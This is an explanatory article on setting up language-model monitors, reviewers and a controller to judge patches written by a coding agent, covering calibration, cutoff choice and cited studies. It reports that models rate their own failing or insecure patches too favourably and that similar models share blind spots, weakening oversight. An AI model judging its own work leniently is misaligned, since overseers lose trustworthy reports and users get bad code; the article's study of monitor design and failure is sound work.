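# Using language models to judge another model's code: how to set up a generator, a monitor and independent reviewers

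## What the generator, the monitor and the reviewers do

Automated code review uses software to judge a proposed change to a program before it is merged. Static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of error, have long done some of this work. Large language models can do a different part, because they can compare a change with the request behind it and comment on whether the logic is right. Increasingly, a language model also writes the change, so one model judges another's code.

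Models fill three roles. A *generator* writes a code change, called a *patch* or *diff*, which lists the lines removed and added. A *monitor* gives every patch a risk score. One or more *reviewers*, which may come from other vendors, each judge the patch separately. Ordinary code, called the *controller*, then combines the monitor's and reviewers' results and applies the team's rule for accepting or rejecting the patch.

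### Code volume and review time

Companies give this work to models mainly because people no longer keep up with it. On GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code, developers submit patches as *pull requests*. According to GitHub, AI agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, which was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*, 2026).

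*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend at Meta, where the amount of code in each human-merged patch grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of patches per developer grew by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of this increase to coding agents. If both growth figures cover the same patches, a Meta developer now produces roughly three times as much code as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of patches reviewed within 24 hours fell.

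Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed data from 22,000 developers in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same two years, but the direction agrees with Meta's. Faros also found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests. GitHub's figure is 40% because it counts any pull request whose first draft came from an agent, while Faros counts only those that an agent wrote and submitted without a human starting the work.

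Models already do a fair amount of code review, and quite often the agent that wrote the code also checks it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, as Kerner (2026) reported in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...*. An overlapping 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and both results favor its business. However, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, so many of these organizations use the agent's review of its own work in addition to a human review. It is less clear how thorough the human review is, since 58% said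 they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

### One patch from issue to merge

Suppose a program crashes when a user exports an empty table. Someone writes an *issue*, a description of what is wrong or what is wanted. The issue goes to a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The agent finds the export function and edits it. It may also write and run a test. It then submits its changes as a diff, say four lines removed and nine added.

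The project's automated tests then run on the patched code. Suppose they all pass. The patch may still be faulty, because the tests may never export an empty table or check what the exported file contains. So the judges also read the patch. The monitor estimates a 30% chance of failure, and one reviewer estimates 15%. A second reviewer estimates 60% and notes that the patched program now writes a file with no header row. The controller combines the three numbers into one estimate and compares it with a limit the team has set. Then it merges the patch, rejects it or passes it to a person.

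Meta runs a similar system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), on live code. When a patch comes from an AI agent, fixed rules first screen out patches that Meta wants people to handle, such as those to open-source code or from automated sources with no record of safe changes. Next, a machine-learned model predicts how likely the patch is to cause a production incident, and only patches under a risk limit go further. A language model then reads the code and sorts each change into safe categories, such as removing dead code or adding logging, or flags a risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. A single risk flag sends the patch to a human reviewer. A patch that clears every stage merges after a delay, during which a person can still stop it. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 patches, including human-written ones, and merged more than 331,000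 of them.

### What goes into each role and what comes out

| Role | Takes in | Gives out | Counterpart at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The issue and the code base, usually with tools for running code | A patch | Coding agents (and human developers) |
| Monitor | Every patch, with whatever context the team supplies | A risk score or a warning | The model that predicts production incidents |
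| Reviewer | A patch, the issue and some of the surrounding code, sometimes with tools | A failure probability, a verdict or written findings | The language model that sorts changes into safe and risky |
| Controller | The judges' scores and the team's rule | Accept, reject or pass to a person | RADAR's gates and risk limits |

The monitor and the reviewers are more alike than they look in the table. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) gave five models, one monitor and four reviewers, the same issue, patch and surrounding code. The monitor differed only in how the researchers used its output. They treated its score as a separate piece of evidence about each patch, which they could add to any reviewer's estimate or leave out. The difference is more visible at Meta, where the incident predictor scores every patch and the language model only has to read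 the ones that get past it.

Other papers use these terms differently. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), calls automated code review an "output monitor". The term comes from AI safety, where monitoring means watching any aspect of a model, including its written reasoning, its actions and the activity inside its network. Code review counts as output monitoring because code is the model's output. Kudum and colleagues use "monitor" for the model that scores every patch and "reviewer" for the models that assess it separately. In their terms, the OpenAI tool is a reviewer, because it reads a pull request and leaves comments on it.

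### False accepts and false rejects

A *false accept* is a bad patch that the judges let through, and a *false reject* is a good patch that they turn away. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, call these errors "false success" and "false alarm". They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 agent-written patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, to Django, a Python web framework. At its medium effort setting, the model accepted 26 of the wrong patches (a false-accept rate of 47%) and rejected 2 of the correct ones (a false-reject rate of 6%). These were hard cases, since every wrong patch had already passed the tests that came with its issue.

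A judge's false-accept and false-reject rates mean little separately, because a judge can bring either one to zero by always rejecting or always accepting.

The false-accept rate is the share of bad patches that the reviewer accepts, but a team probably cares more about the share of bad patches among those it merges, which also depends on how many incoming patches are bad. Shen and colleagues calculated this effect for their reviewer. If about one incoming patch in six is wrong, 83.3% of patches are correct without a reviewer, and 90.9% of the patches the reviewer accepts are correct. If half the incoming patches are wrong, only 66.6% of the accepted patches are correct, even though the reviewer is just as good.

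The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false accept can expose users to a bug or a security hole, while a false reject mostly leads to another attempt and some frustration. This is why the controller is a separate part. Suppose a patch has a 20% chance of failing and each kind of error counts as a loss of 1. Accepting the patch then has an average loss of 0.2 and rejecting it has an average loss of 0.8, so the controller should accept. If the team decides that merging a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the average loss from accepting rises to 2.0 and the loss from rejecting stays at 0.8. The controller should then reject the same patch, even though its chance of failing is still 20%. Kudum and colleagues build their study around the principle that the harm from each error should change the threshold for acceptance but not the estimate of risk.

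### The test harness as a label

Counting a judge's errors requires knowing which patches were bad. Researchers usually determine this with a *test harness*, a set of automated tests and the software that runs them. If a harness requires 40 tests to pass and a patch passes 39, the patch gets the label "failed". In experiments, the judges normally don't see these tests or their results, so they are in effect predicting the outcome.

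The label takes little effort to produce and anyone can reproduce it, but it is narrower than "good code". A harness pass is no evidence that a patch is easy to maintain, and it is evidence of security only where a test checks for it. In one pair of patches that Kudum and colleagues looked at, one was labelled "passed" and the other "failed", even though the production code was identical byte for byte and only auxiliary files differed.

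Weak tests are the more common problem. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues, with tests that people screened for fairness. Another research group later wrote stronger tests for the same issues, called SWE-ABS. Shen and colleagues report that 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that passed the original tests (18.6%) fail the stronger ones. A judge that rejected those patches would be marked wrong under the original labels, even though it agreed with the stronger tests.

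Stronger tests also introduce errors, though. When Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels against written rules, 11 changed. Seven "wrong" patches were relabeled correct because the failing test required a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function, and an eighth because the test was broken. Three "correct" patches were relabeled wrong because they failed on inputs that the official fix handled but no test covered. So when a reviewer and a test harness disagree, the reviewer is sometimes right, and an error rate measured against the harness partly reflects the harness's own errors.

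### Calibration and the Brier score

A judge that returns a probability also needs to be checked for whether that probability is accurate. *Calibration* uses labelled examples to adjust a judge's scores so that, for example, about 20% of the patches with a score of 20% fail. If a reviewer gave 20% to a hundred patches and 35 of them failed, calibration would change that reviewer's 20% to 35%. In practice, people adjust the whole range of scores together. Kudum and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from raw score to probability on patches from 160 issues, froze it, and then applied it to patches from 200 other issues in different code bases.

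Calibration adjusts a judge's probabilities to match how often the predicted outcomes occur, but it can't help the judge tell good patches from bad ones. If half the patches in a set fail, a reviewer that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

The *Brier score* is sensitive to both. It is the average, over all patches, of the squared difference between the judge's probability of failure and the outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0. A reviewer that gives a patch a 20% chance of failing scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 1% estimate for a patch that fails scores 0.98, close to the worst possible. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a judge has to score below that to be worth running. After calibration, the four reviewers that Kudum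 and colleagues tested scored between 0.2216 and 0.2496, so the best did somewhat better than a constant 50% and the worst did almost the same.

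## Assigning the roles in a system with one monitor and four reviewers

Kudum and colleagues released the prompts, the monitor's 720 scores, all 15,792 reviewer responses and the analysis code from their July 2026 study, and the code runs on an ordinary processor. Their documentation is detailed enough for another team to copy the study, or to keep its layout and test its own judges with different models and patches.

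### The six models

| Role | Model | Vendor | Platform and pinned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | Alibaba | OpenHands 0.54.0, vLLM 0.9.0 |
| Monitor | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Google AI Studio, version 20260519 |
| Reviewer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Azure, version 2026-04-23 |
| Reviewer | Grok-4.3 | xAI | Azure, version 1 |
| Reviewer | Mistral-medium-3.5 | Mistral | Azure GlobalStandard, version 1 |
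| Reviewer | GPT-5.5/Codex | OpenAI | Codex CLI 0.145.0, medium reasoning effort |

OpenHands is open-source software that turns a language model into a coding agent, and vLLM is a program for running open models on one's own servers. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line.

*Pinning* a model means using one exact version of it. This matters a lot for judges, because a team fits its calibration curve and cutoffs to the scores of one version. If the vendor updates the model, the scores can shift, and the curve and cutoffs may no longer fit them.

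The monitor is a general-purpose language model working from a prompt, unlike Meta's incident predictor. Google's *Gemini 3.5* announcement promotes Flash for agents and coding, and lists Google AI Studio as one way for developers to call it. Kudum and colleagues call the monitor "operational" because it is a real running model. They also used simulated warnings, which no model generated.

The four reviewers run under different conditions. GPT-5.5 runs through Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with its tools unavailable, and the other three run through Azure. The services also offer different sampling settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. If GPT-5.5 scores better than Grok, some of the difference could come from the software around the model.

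### Where the patches come from

Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches before the study began. Nebius, a cloud-computing company, had run it inside OpenHands on thousands of real GitHub issues and published the results. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* describes 67,074 attempts at issues from 1,823 Python repositories; 32,161 of the attempts (48%) succeeded. In each attempt the agent could explore the code, edit files and run commands and tests for up to 100 turns, and it took 64 turns on average.

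The issues come from *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 21,336 tasks that Nebius researchers built automatically from about 450,000 pull requests. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a single issue and changed both code and tests. They split each one into a solution patch and a test patch, then ran the tests with and without the solution. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the solution, every such test passed with it, and no test that had passed before began to fail.

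The same tests then check an agent's patch. For the export bug described earlier, the patched program would have to pass a test that used to crash on an empty table and still pass the tests for ordinary tables.

Kudum and colleagues took 360 issues from this archive, each with one passing and one failing patch. Their filters checked, among other things, whether a patch applied cleanly, duplicated another patch, closely resembled the official fix or was too long for a prompt. They relied on the archived test results and did not rerun the full harness on all 720 patches.

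Pairing limits the study to issues that the generator, Qwen3-Coder, solved in some attempts but not others, because the archive holds no pair for an issue it always or never solved. Pairing also sets the failure rate at exactly 50%, which is close to the 52% in the whole archive but may be far from the rate in a team's own pull requests.

A team that wants fresh patches has to run the generator itself, and small settings matter. Nebius stayed on OpenHands 0.54.0 because the next release added a security parameter that affects what the agent can do. It also switched off the feature that shortens long histories. It recommends running one task at a time because parallel runs caused build failures. Patches from OpenHands need some processing before they apply correctly, and an evaluation pipeline that skips this step can record valid patches as failures.

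### Three sets of issues with no shared repositories

| Set | Issues | Patches | Repositories | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration A | 80 | 160 | 45 | Choose the monitor's cutoff; fit the calibration curves |
| Calibration B | 80 | 160 | 42 | Check the cutoff; fit the calibration curves |
| Evaluation | 200 | 400 | 114 | Measure performance with the cutoff and curves frozen |

All the issues from one repository go into the same set, and no repository supplies more than five. If the sets shared a repository, a calibration curve could reflect that project's quirks, such as unusually strict tests, and look more accurate on the evaluation set than it would be on a new project.

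### How each judge answers

Every judge sees the issue, the full diff and the code within 40 lines of each change. Kudum and colleagues froze the monitor's 720 scores, one for each patch, so that all four reviewers are paired with the same scores.

Each reviewer call is *stateless*, so the reviewer has no memory of other patches or its own earlier answers. It has no tools and no access to other reviewers' answers. A strict response format sets the answer's required fields, their order and the range of permitted values. In the simplest call, the reviewer returns a failure probability and a short explanation.

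The analysis uses only the structured fields, not the explanation. If a service error or formatting problem causes a call to fail, a retry replaces it, so each planned question has exactly one answer. Such problems seem to have been rare, at least for GPT-5.5/Codex, which needed 3,950 attempts to produce 3,948 answers.

### From a risk score to a WARNING or CLEAR card

The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1, but a reviewer that receives the monitor's evidence sees only a *card* that reads WARNING or CLEAR. Someone therefore has to choose the score at which CLEAR becomes WARNING. Kudum and colleagues chose it with *Youden's J*, a measure that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests:

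J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*Sensitivity* is the share of failing patches that get a WARNING, and *specificity* is the share of passing patches that get a CLEAR. J is the warning rate among failing patches minus the warning rate among passing ones. A perfect card has a J of 1, and a card that warns at random has a J of about 0.

The procedure is to try each possible cutoff on calibration set A, compute J and keep the cutoff with the highest value. In a tie, Kudum and colleagues preferred the cutoff with the higher specificity. The winner was .10, so a patch gets a WARNING if the monitor puts its risk at 10% or more. They then applied this cutoff unchanged to the other two sets. The published rates correspond to the following counts:

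| Set | Failing patches with a WARNING | Passing patches with a WARNING | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration A | 41 of 80 | 22 of 80 | .513 | .725 | .238 |
| Calibration B | 39 of 80 | 35 of 80 | .488 | .562 | .050 |
| Evaluation | 109 of 200 | 70 of 200 | .545 | .650 | .195 |

A cutoff of 10% is low for a collection in which half the patches fail. On the evaluation set, the monitor scored 221 of the 400 patches below 10%, and 91 of those (41%) failed. The raw score understates the chance of failure by far too much to be used as a probability, although it still gives some information about which patches are worse.

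### Why J fell to .05

On calibration set B, the card was nearly useless. The monitor warned about 39 failing patches and 35 passing ones, so a WARNING raised the chance of failure only from 50% to 53%. A team that had looked only at set A would have expected 65%.

Some decline is normal, because the cutoff was chosen partly for how well it fit chance features of set A. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled data from 44,503 people and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In samples of 100 people, the cutoff with the highest J ranged from 2 to 21, although the best cutoff for the full dataset was 8. These samples overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for samples of 1,000. When the researchers fixed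 the cutoff in advance, the average accuracy estimates were about right at every sample size. This is a good reason to measure the card on patches that weren't used to choose its cutoff.

It is hard to say how much of the monitor's decline this explains. About a tenth of the people in the questionnaire data had depression, so a sample of 1,000 contained about 100 cases, the closest match to the 80 failing patches in set A. By that comparison, the inflation should be small. But the questionnaire, with a J of about .62, separates its two groups much better than the monitor does. When the signal is weak, chance has more influence on which cutoff comes out best, so the monitor's inflation could be larger.

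Luck can also explain much of the rest. A rough calculation that treats the patches as independent gives the J on set B a margin of error of about ±.15, so the true value could be anywhere from −.10 to .20. The evaluation set is larger, and its J of .195 has a margin of about ±.10. Combining the two sets gives a J of .154, with warnings on 53% of failing patches and 38% of passing ones. This is probably the fairest single estimate of the card's performance, which is weak but better than chance.

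### The costs hidden in the cutoff

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing a cutoff by Youden's J treats one missed bad case as equal to (1 − P)/P false alarms, where P is the share of bad cases. The two kinds of error therefore count equally only when half the cases are bad. If a quarter of a team's patches fail, the cutoff treats one missed failure as equal to three false alarms, even if nobody on the team chose that ratio.

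The choice therefore suits the balanced set of Kudum and colleagues when both errors are equally harmful, but not when a policy counts a false accept as ten times as harmful as a false reject. Under that policy, the best cutoff on the same patches could well be lower, so that the monitor catches more failures and raises more false alarms. Kudum and colleagues nevertheless used the same card under both policies, which kept the evidence constant while the harm assigned to each error changed.

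Smits advises against setting any cutoff for a test until someone has settled how serious its errors are. In code review, that means keeping the monitor's full score for as long as possible.

### Simulated cards with a stated reliability

Kudum and colleagues also showed the reviewers made-up cards, each with a stated reliability of 55%, 80% or 95%. An 80% card, for example, gives a WARNING for 80% of failing patches and a CLEAR for 80% of passing ones. Such a card's J is twice its reliability minus 1, which gives .10, .60 and .90 for the three levels. The real monitor's J on the evaluation set is .195, much closer to the 55% card's J than to the 80% card's.

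With the simulated cards, the researchers can show a reviewer the same patch once with a WARNING and once with a CLEAR, so that only the card changes. They can also calculate how much the card should change the reviewer's estimate. A WARNING from an 80% card multiplies the odds of failure by .80/.20, or 4, so a reviewer that would otherwise estimate a 50% chance of failure (odds of 1 to 1) should estimate 80% (4 to 1). On the evaluation set, a WARNING from Gemini multiplied the odds by only about 1.6, which takes 50% to 61%.

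The made-up cards can't show whether the monitor is any good, though, so a team deciding whether to pay for one needs the real scores.

### Two ways to connect the parts

The study compares a single prompt, in which the reviewer handles all the evidence and makes the decision, with a pipeline in which code combines the evidence and makes the decision.

```
ONE PROMPT

issue, patch, code ----+
monitor's card --------+--> reviewer --> probability and
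costs and risk limit --+                 accept/reject

SEPARATED PIPELINE

issue, patch, code --> reviewer --> probability --+

|
issue, patch, code --> monitor ---> risk score ---+--> controller --> accept/reject

|
error costs --------------------------------------+
```

The single prompt gives the reviewer the patch, the card, the fact that half of patches fail, the weight of each error and the highest risk at which it may accept. That limit is 50% when the errors count equally and about 9.1% when a false accept counts ten times as much as a false reject. The reviewer returns a probability and an action. In the controlled version of this test, the prompts for the two policies are identical except for the two lines that give the weights and the limit. The reviewers' probabilities changed anyway, which is the main argument for the separated pipeline.

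In the pipeline, the reviewer gets no card, costs or limit, and returns only a probability. Code then combines that probability with the monitor's full score in a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × (reviewer's log-odds) + b₂ × (monitor's log-odds)

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is infinite when p is 0 or 1. Kudum and colleagues therefore moved any score below .001 or above .999 to the nearer limit before fitting the three *b* values on the two calibration sets. If the monitor added nothing to what the reviewer provided, b₂ would be near zero.

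The controller converts the result back to a probability before applying the limit. If a team changes its mind about costs, it can change one number in the code and reuse every score.

Comparing the two systems is slightly unfair to the single prompt because it gets less information. Patches with monitor scores of .11 and .90 both produce a WARNING, but the pipeline distinguishes between them. Kudum and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the pipeline that received only the card.

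### The 3,948 responses from each reviewer

| Type of call | What the reviewer gets | Calls per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only | The patch and its context | 720 |
| Repeated risk only | The same prompt again | 40 |
| Controlled tests | Mostly simulated cards, with varying costs and wording | 2,188 |
| Monitor's card, equal costs | The patch, the real card and the policy | 400 |
| Monitor's card, false accept ten times as costly | The patch, the real card and the policy | 400 |
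| Direct choice | Both patches for an issue, with evidence on each | 200 |
| **Total** | | **3,948** |

The controlled tests mostly reuse a small panel of patches. One group of 480 calls covers 80 patches, each with both cards at all three reliabilities. Other groups replace the words WARNING and CLEAR, present the card as prose instead of a table, or ask for the action before the probability. Sixty calls contain only invented numbers, to check whether the reviewer can do the arithmetic.

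The repeated calls measure how much an answer varies when the prompt stays the same. Without them, a reader couldn't distinguish an effect of the costs from ordinary variation between runs. The controlled tests include another 80 repeats for the same purpose, using prompts that ask for both a probability and an action.

A team that only wants to run the separated pipeline needs far fewer calls. For 720 patches, it needs 720 monitor scores and 720 risk-only answers from each reviewer it tries. The other 3,228 calls per reviewer are for studying how the reviewers behave, and a team could repeat a small selection of them whenever it changes models.

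### No panel, no feedback and no self-review

The four reviewers work in parallel and do not vote. Kudum and colleagues combined each reviewer separately with the monitor, so the main experiment amounts to four trials of a system with two judges. They combined the reviewers with one another only in a secondary analysis.

The generator also receives no feedback. In everyday use, a coding agent often receives a reviewer's objection and tries to fix the problem. Here the patches came from an archive, and the analysis did not use the reviewers' explanations. The study can therefore inform a decision to accept or reject a patch, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers' comments would lead to a better one.

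It also can't show that separating the writer from the judges helps, because no Qwen model reviewed the patches. Adding Qwen3-Coder as a fifth reviewer would not settle this, because if it judged its own patches badly, it might simply be a poor reviewer. A fair test needs patches from at least two generators, with each generator reviewing its own patches and the others'. Researchers could then check whether a model accepts more of its own bad patches than its general skill as a reviewer would predict.

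## Why the model that wrote the patch should not be its only judge

The simplest way to get a patch reviewed is to ask the coding agent that wrote it whether it is correct. The agent already has the issue and the code, so asking takes little extra effort, and LeadDev's survey found the practice common. There are several reasons to distrust the answer, and they need different remedies. For example, opening a new session removes the conversation in which the agent wrote the patch, but it doesn't change which mistakes the model tends to make.

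### Reviewing in the same conversation

The patch for the export bug writes a file with no header row when the table is empty. Suppose the agent had decided that an empty file needs no header. If the review happens in the same conversation, the model reads that decision and the reasons for it before it reads the patch. It may then check only whether the patch carries out the plan, not whether the plan fits the issue. A judge that sees only the issue, the code and the patch has to work out for itself whether the file needs a header.

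Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well models judge their own patches. They had models write patches for real GitHub issues and rate each patch's correctness, then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch came from the user. Passing patches got higher ratings than failing ones 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% in the next turn and 89% in the same response, where guessing would give 50%. When models rated patches in the same conversation, ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones, and overrating bad code is the worse mistake for a reviewer. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure patches when they judged them in the same conversation.

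In new conversations, telling the model who wrote the patch typically changed its average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The model's bias toward its own patch also shrank or disappeared when another model's patch was presented as the judge's own earlier turn. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation presents it as the model's own. Moving the patch to a new conversation therefore reduces the bias much more than removing the author's name from the prompt does.

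These conversations were short, with a single writing step before the review. A real coding session can run to dozens of turns, and this experiment doesn't show whether the effect grows or fades over that many turns.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found much less benefit from a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them in either the original session or a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real errors. The new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer in the new session didn't get the original request, so it may have missed some errors as a result. The planted errors also may not be the kind that the model would have reached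 through its own reasoning. I would not read the result as evidence that shared context is harmless, but it makes the size of the benefit uncertain. That uncertainty hardly matters when choosing a setup, because a new session adds so little expense.

### Self-preference and code that really is better

Models also tend to rate their own output above other models' output, even in a new session. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and linked this ability to *self-preference*. The tendency persisted in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight models ranked one another's answers and their own to medical questions. Judges put their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did, and even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest did this.

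A strong model may score its own work above other models' work without bias, because its work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier measurements of self-preference, which compared the scores a judge gave its own work with the scores it gave others' work. Comparing the judge's scores with an outside standard addresses this problem, and for code, tests provide that standard.

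*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models compared their own answers with another model's on short Python tasks, mathematics problems and factual questions. The analysis used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the two strongest models preferred their own answer on the code and factual tasks, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. But when the larger models' own code was wrong, they still chose it in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. Both results can be true because strong models are wrong less often than the models they are compared with. The second result matters more for code review, where the judge's job is to catch bad patches.

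A patch reviewer usually sees one patch, not a pair. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems, then judged whether each solution would pass each of the problem's tests, 5,685 tests in all. The researchers measured how often each judge marked failed tests as passed, then divided its error rate on its own programs by its error rate on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

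| Judge | Share of all verdicts that were correct | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge despite its high ratio. It probably accepted other models' failing code so rarely that even a modest error rate on its own code produced a large ratio. The mistakes remaining in its code could also be harder to spot. To test whether difficulty explained the ratio, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve models had judged them. The easiest group had no data for calculating GPT-5's ratio, but it stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explains part of the effect but not most of it.

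This grouping can't rule out that a high ratio comes from repeated mistakes rather than favoritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem and its program fails a test, it may misread the problem the same way when it judges the program, and mark the test as passed. I suspect this explains much of what gets called self-preference on code. The experiment by Khullar and colleagues is better evidence of favoritism, because it changed how the patch was presented to the judge without changing what the judge knew about programming.

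It is also unclear whether more reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that models favored their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and neither did Pombal and colleagues on an instruction-following test. On that test, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

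If a model misses its own bugs because it misunderstands the problem, asking a second model to review the code helps only to the extent that its misunderstandings differ from the first model's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The wrong answers of one Google model and one Writer model, which have no publicly known connection, matched more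 than 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this generosity extends to any model that resembles the judge. They started from a measure of how often two models are right or wrong together:

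similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so we would expect them to agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

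They then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. But Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 41% to 51%.

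The 60% figure comes from exam questions and doesn't carry over directly to patches. Two models can get an exam question wrong in different ways, but two reviewers that wrongly accept a patch have necessarily given the same answer. For code review, the useful figure is how often both are wrong about the same patch. Still, correlated errors don't seem to be limited to exams or older models. The more recent *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions, and found that errors were correlated across the two kinds of judge.

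### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals warrant launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same one million random inputs. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions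 failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the individual failure rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent.

Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately go wrong in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had studied a single application and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless.

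Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric error. They computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

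Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a single bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three.

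*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for a mix of models. Programs failed together even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

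These experiments concern writing programs rather than reviewing them, but the writer and the reviewer of a patch also work from the same issue. A reviewer that would have computed the wrong circle itself is unlikely to flag that circle in a patch.

### What a second judge catches and what it costs

Suppose a team accepts a patch only if two judges both accept it. Each judge misses a share *q* of the bad patches, and *r* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide. Then:

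share of bad patches that both judges miss = q² + r × q(1 − q)

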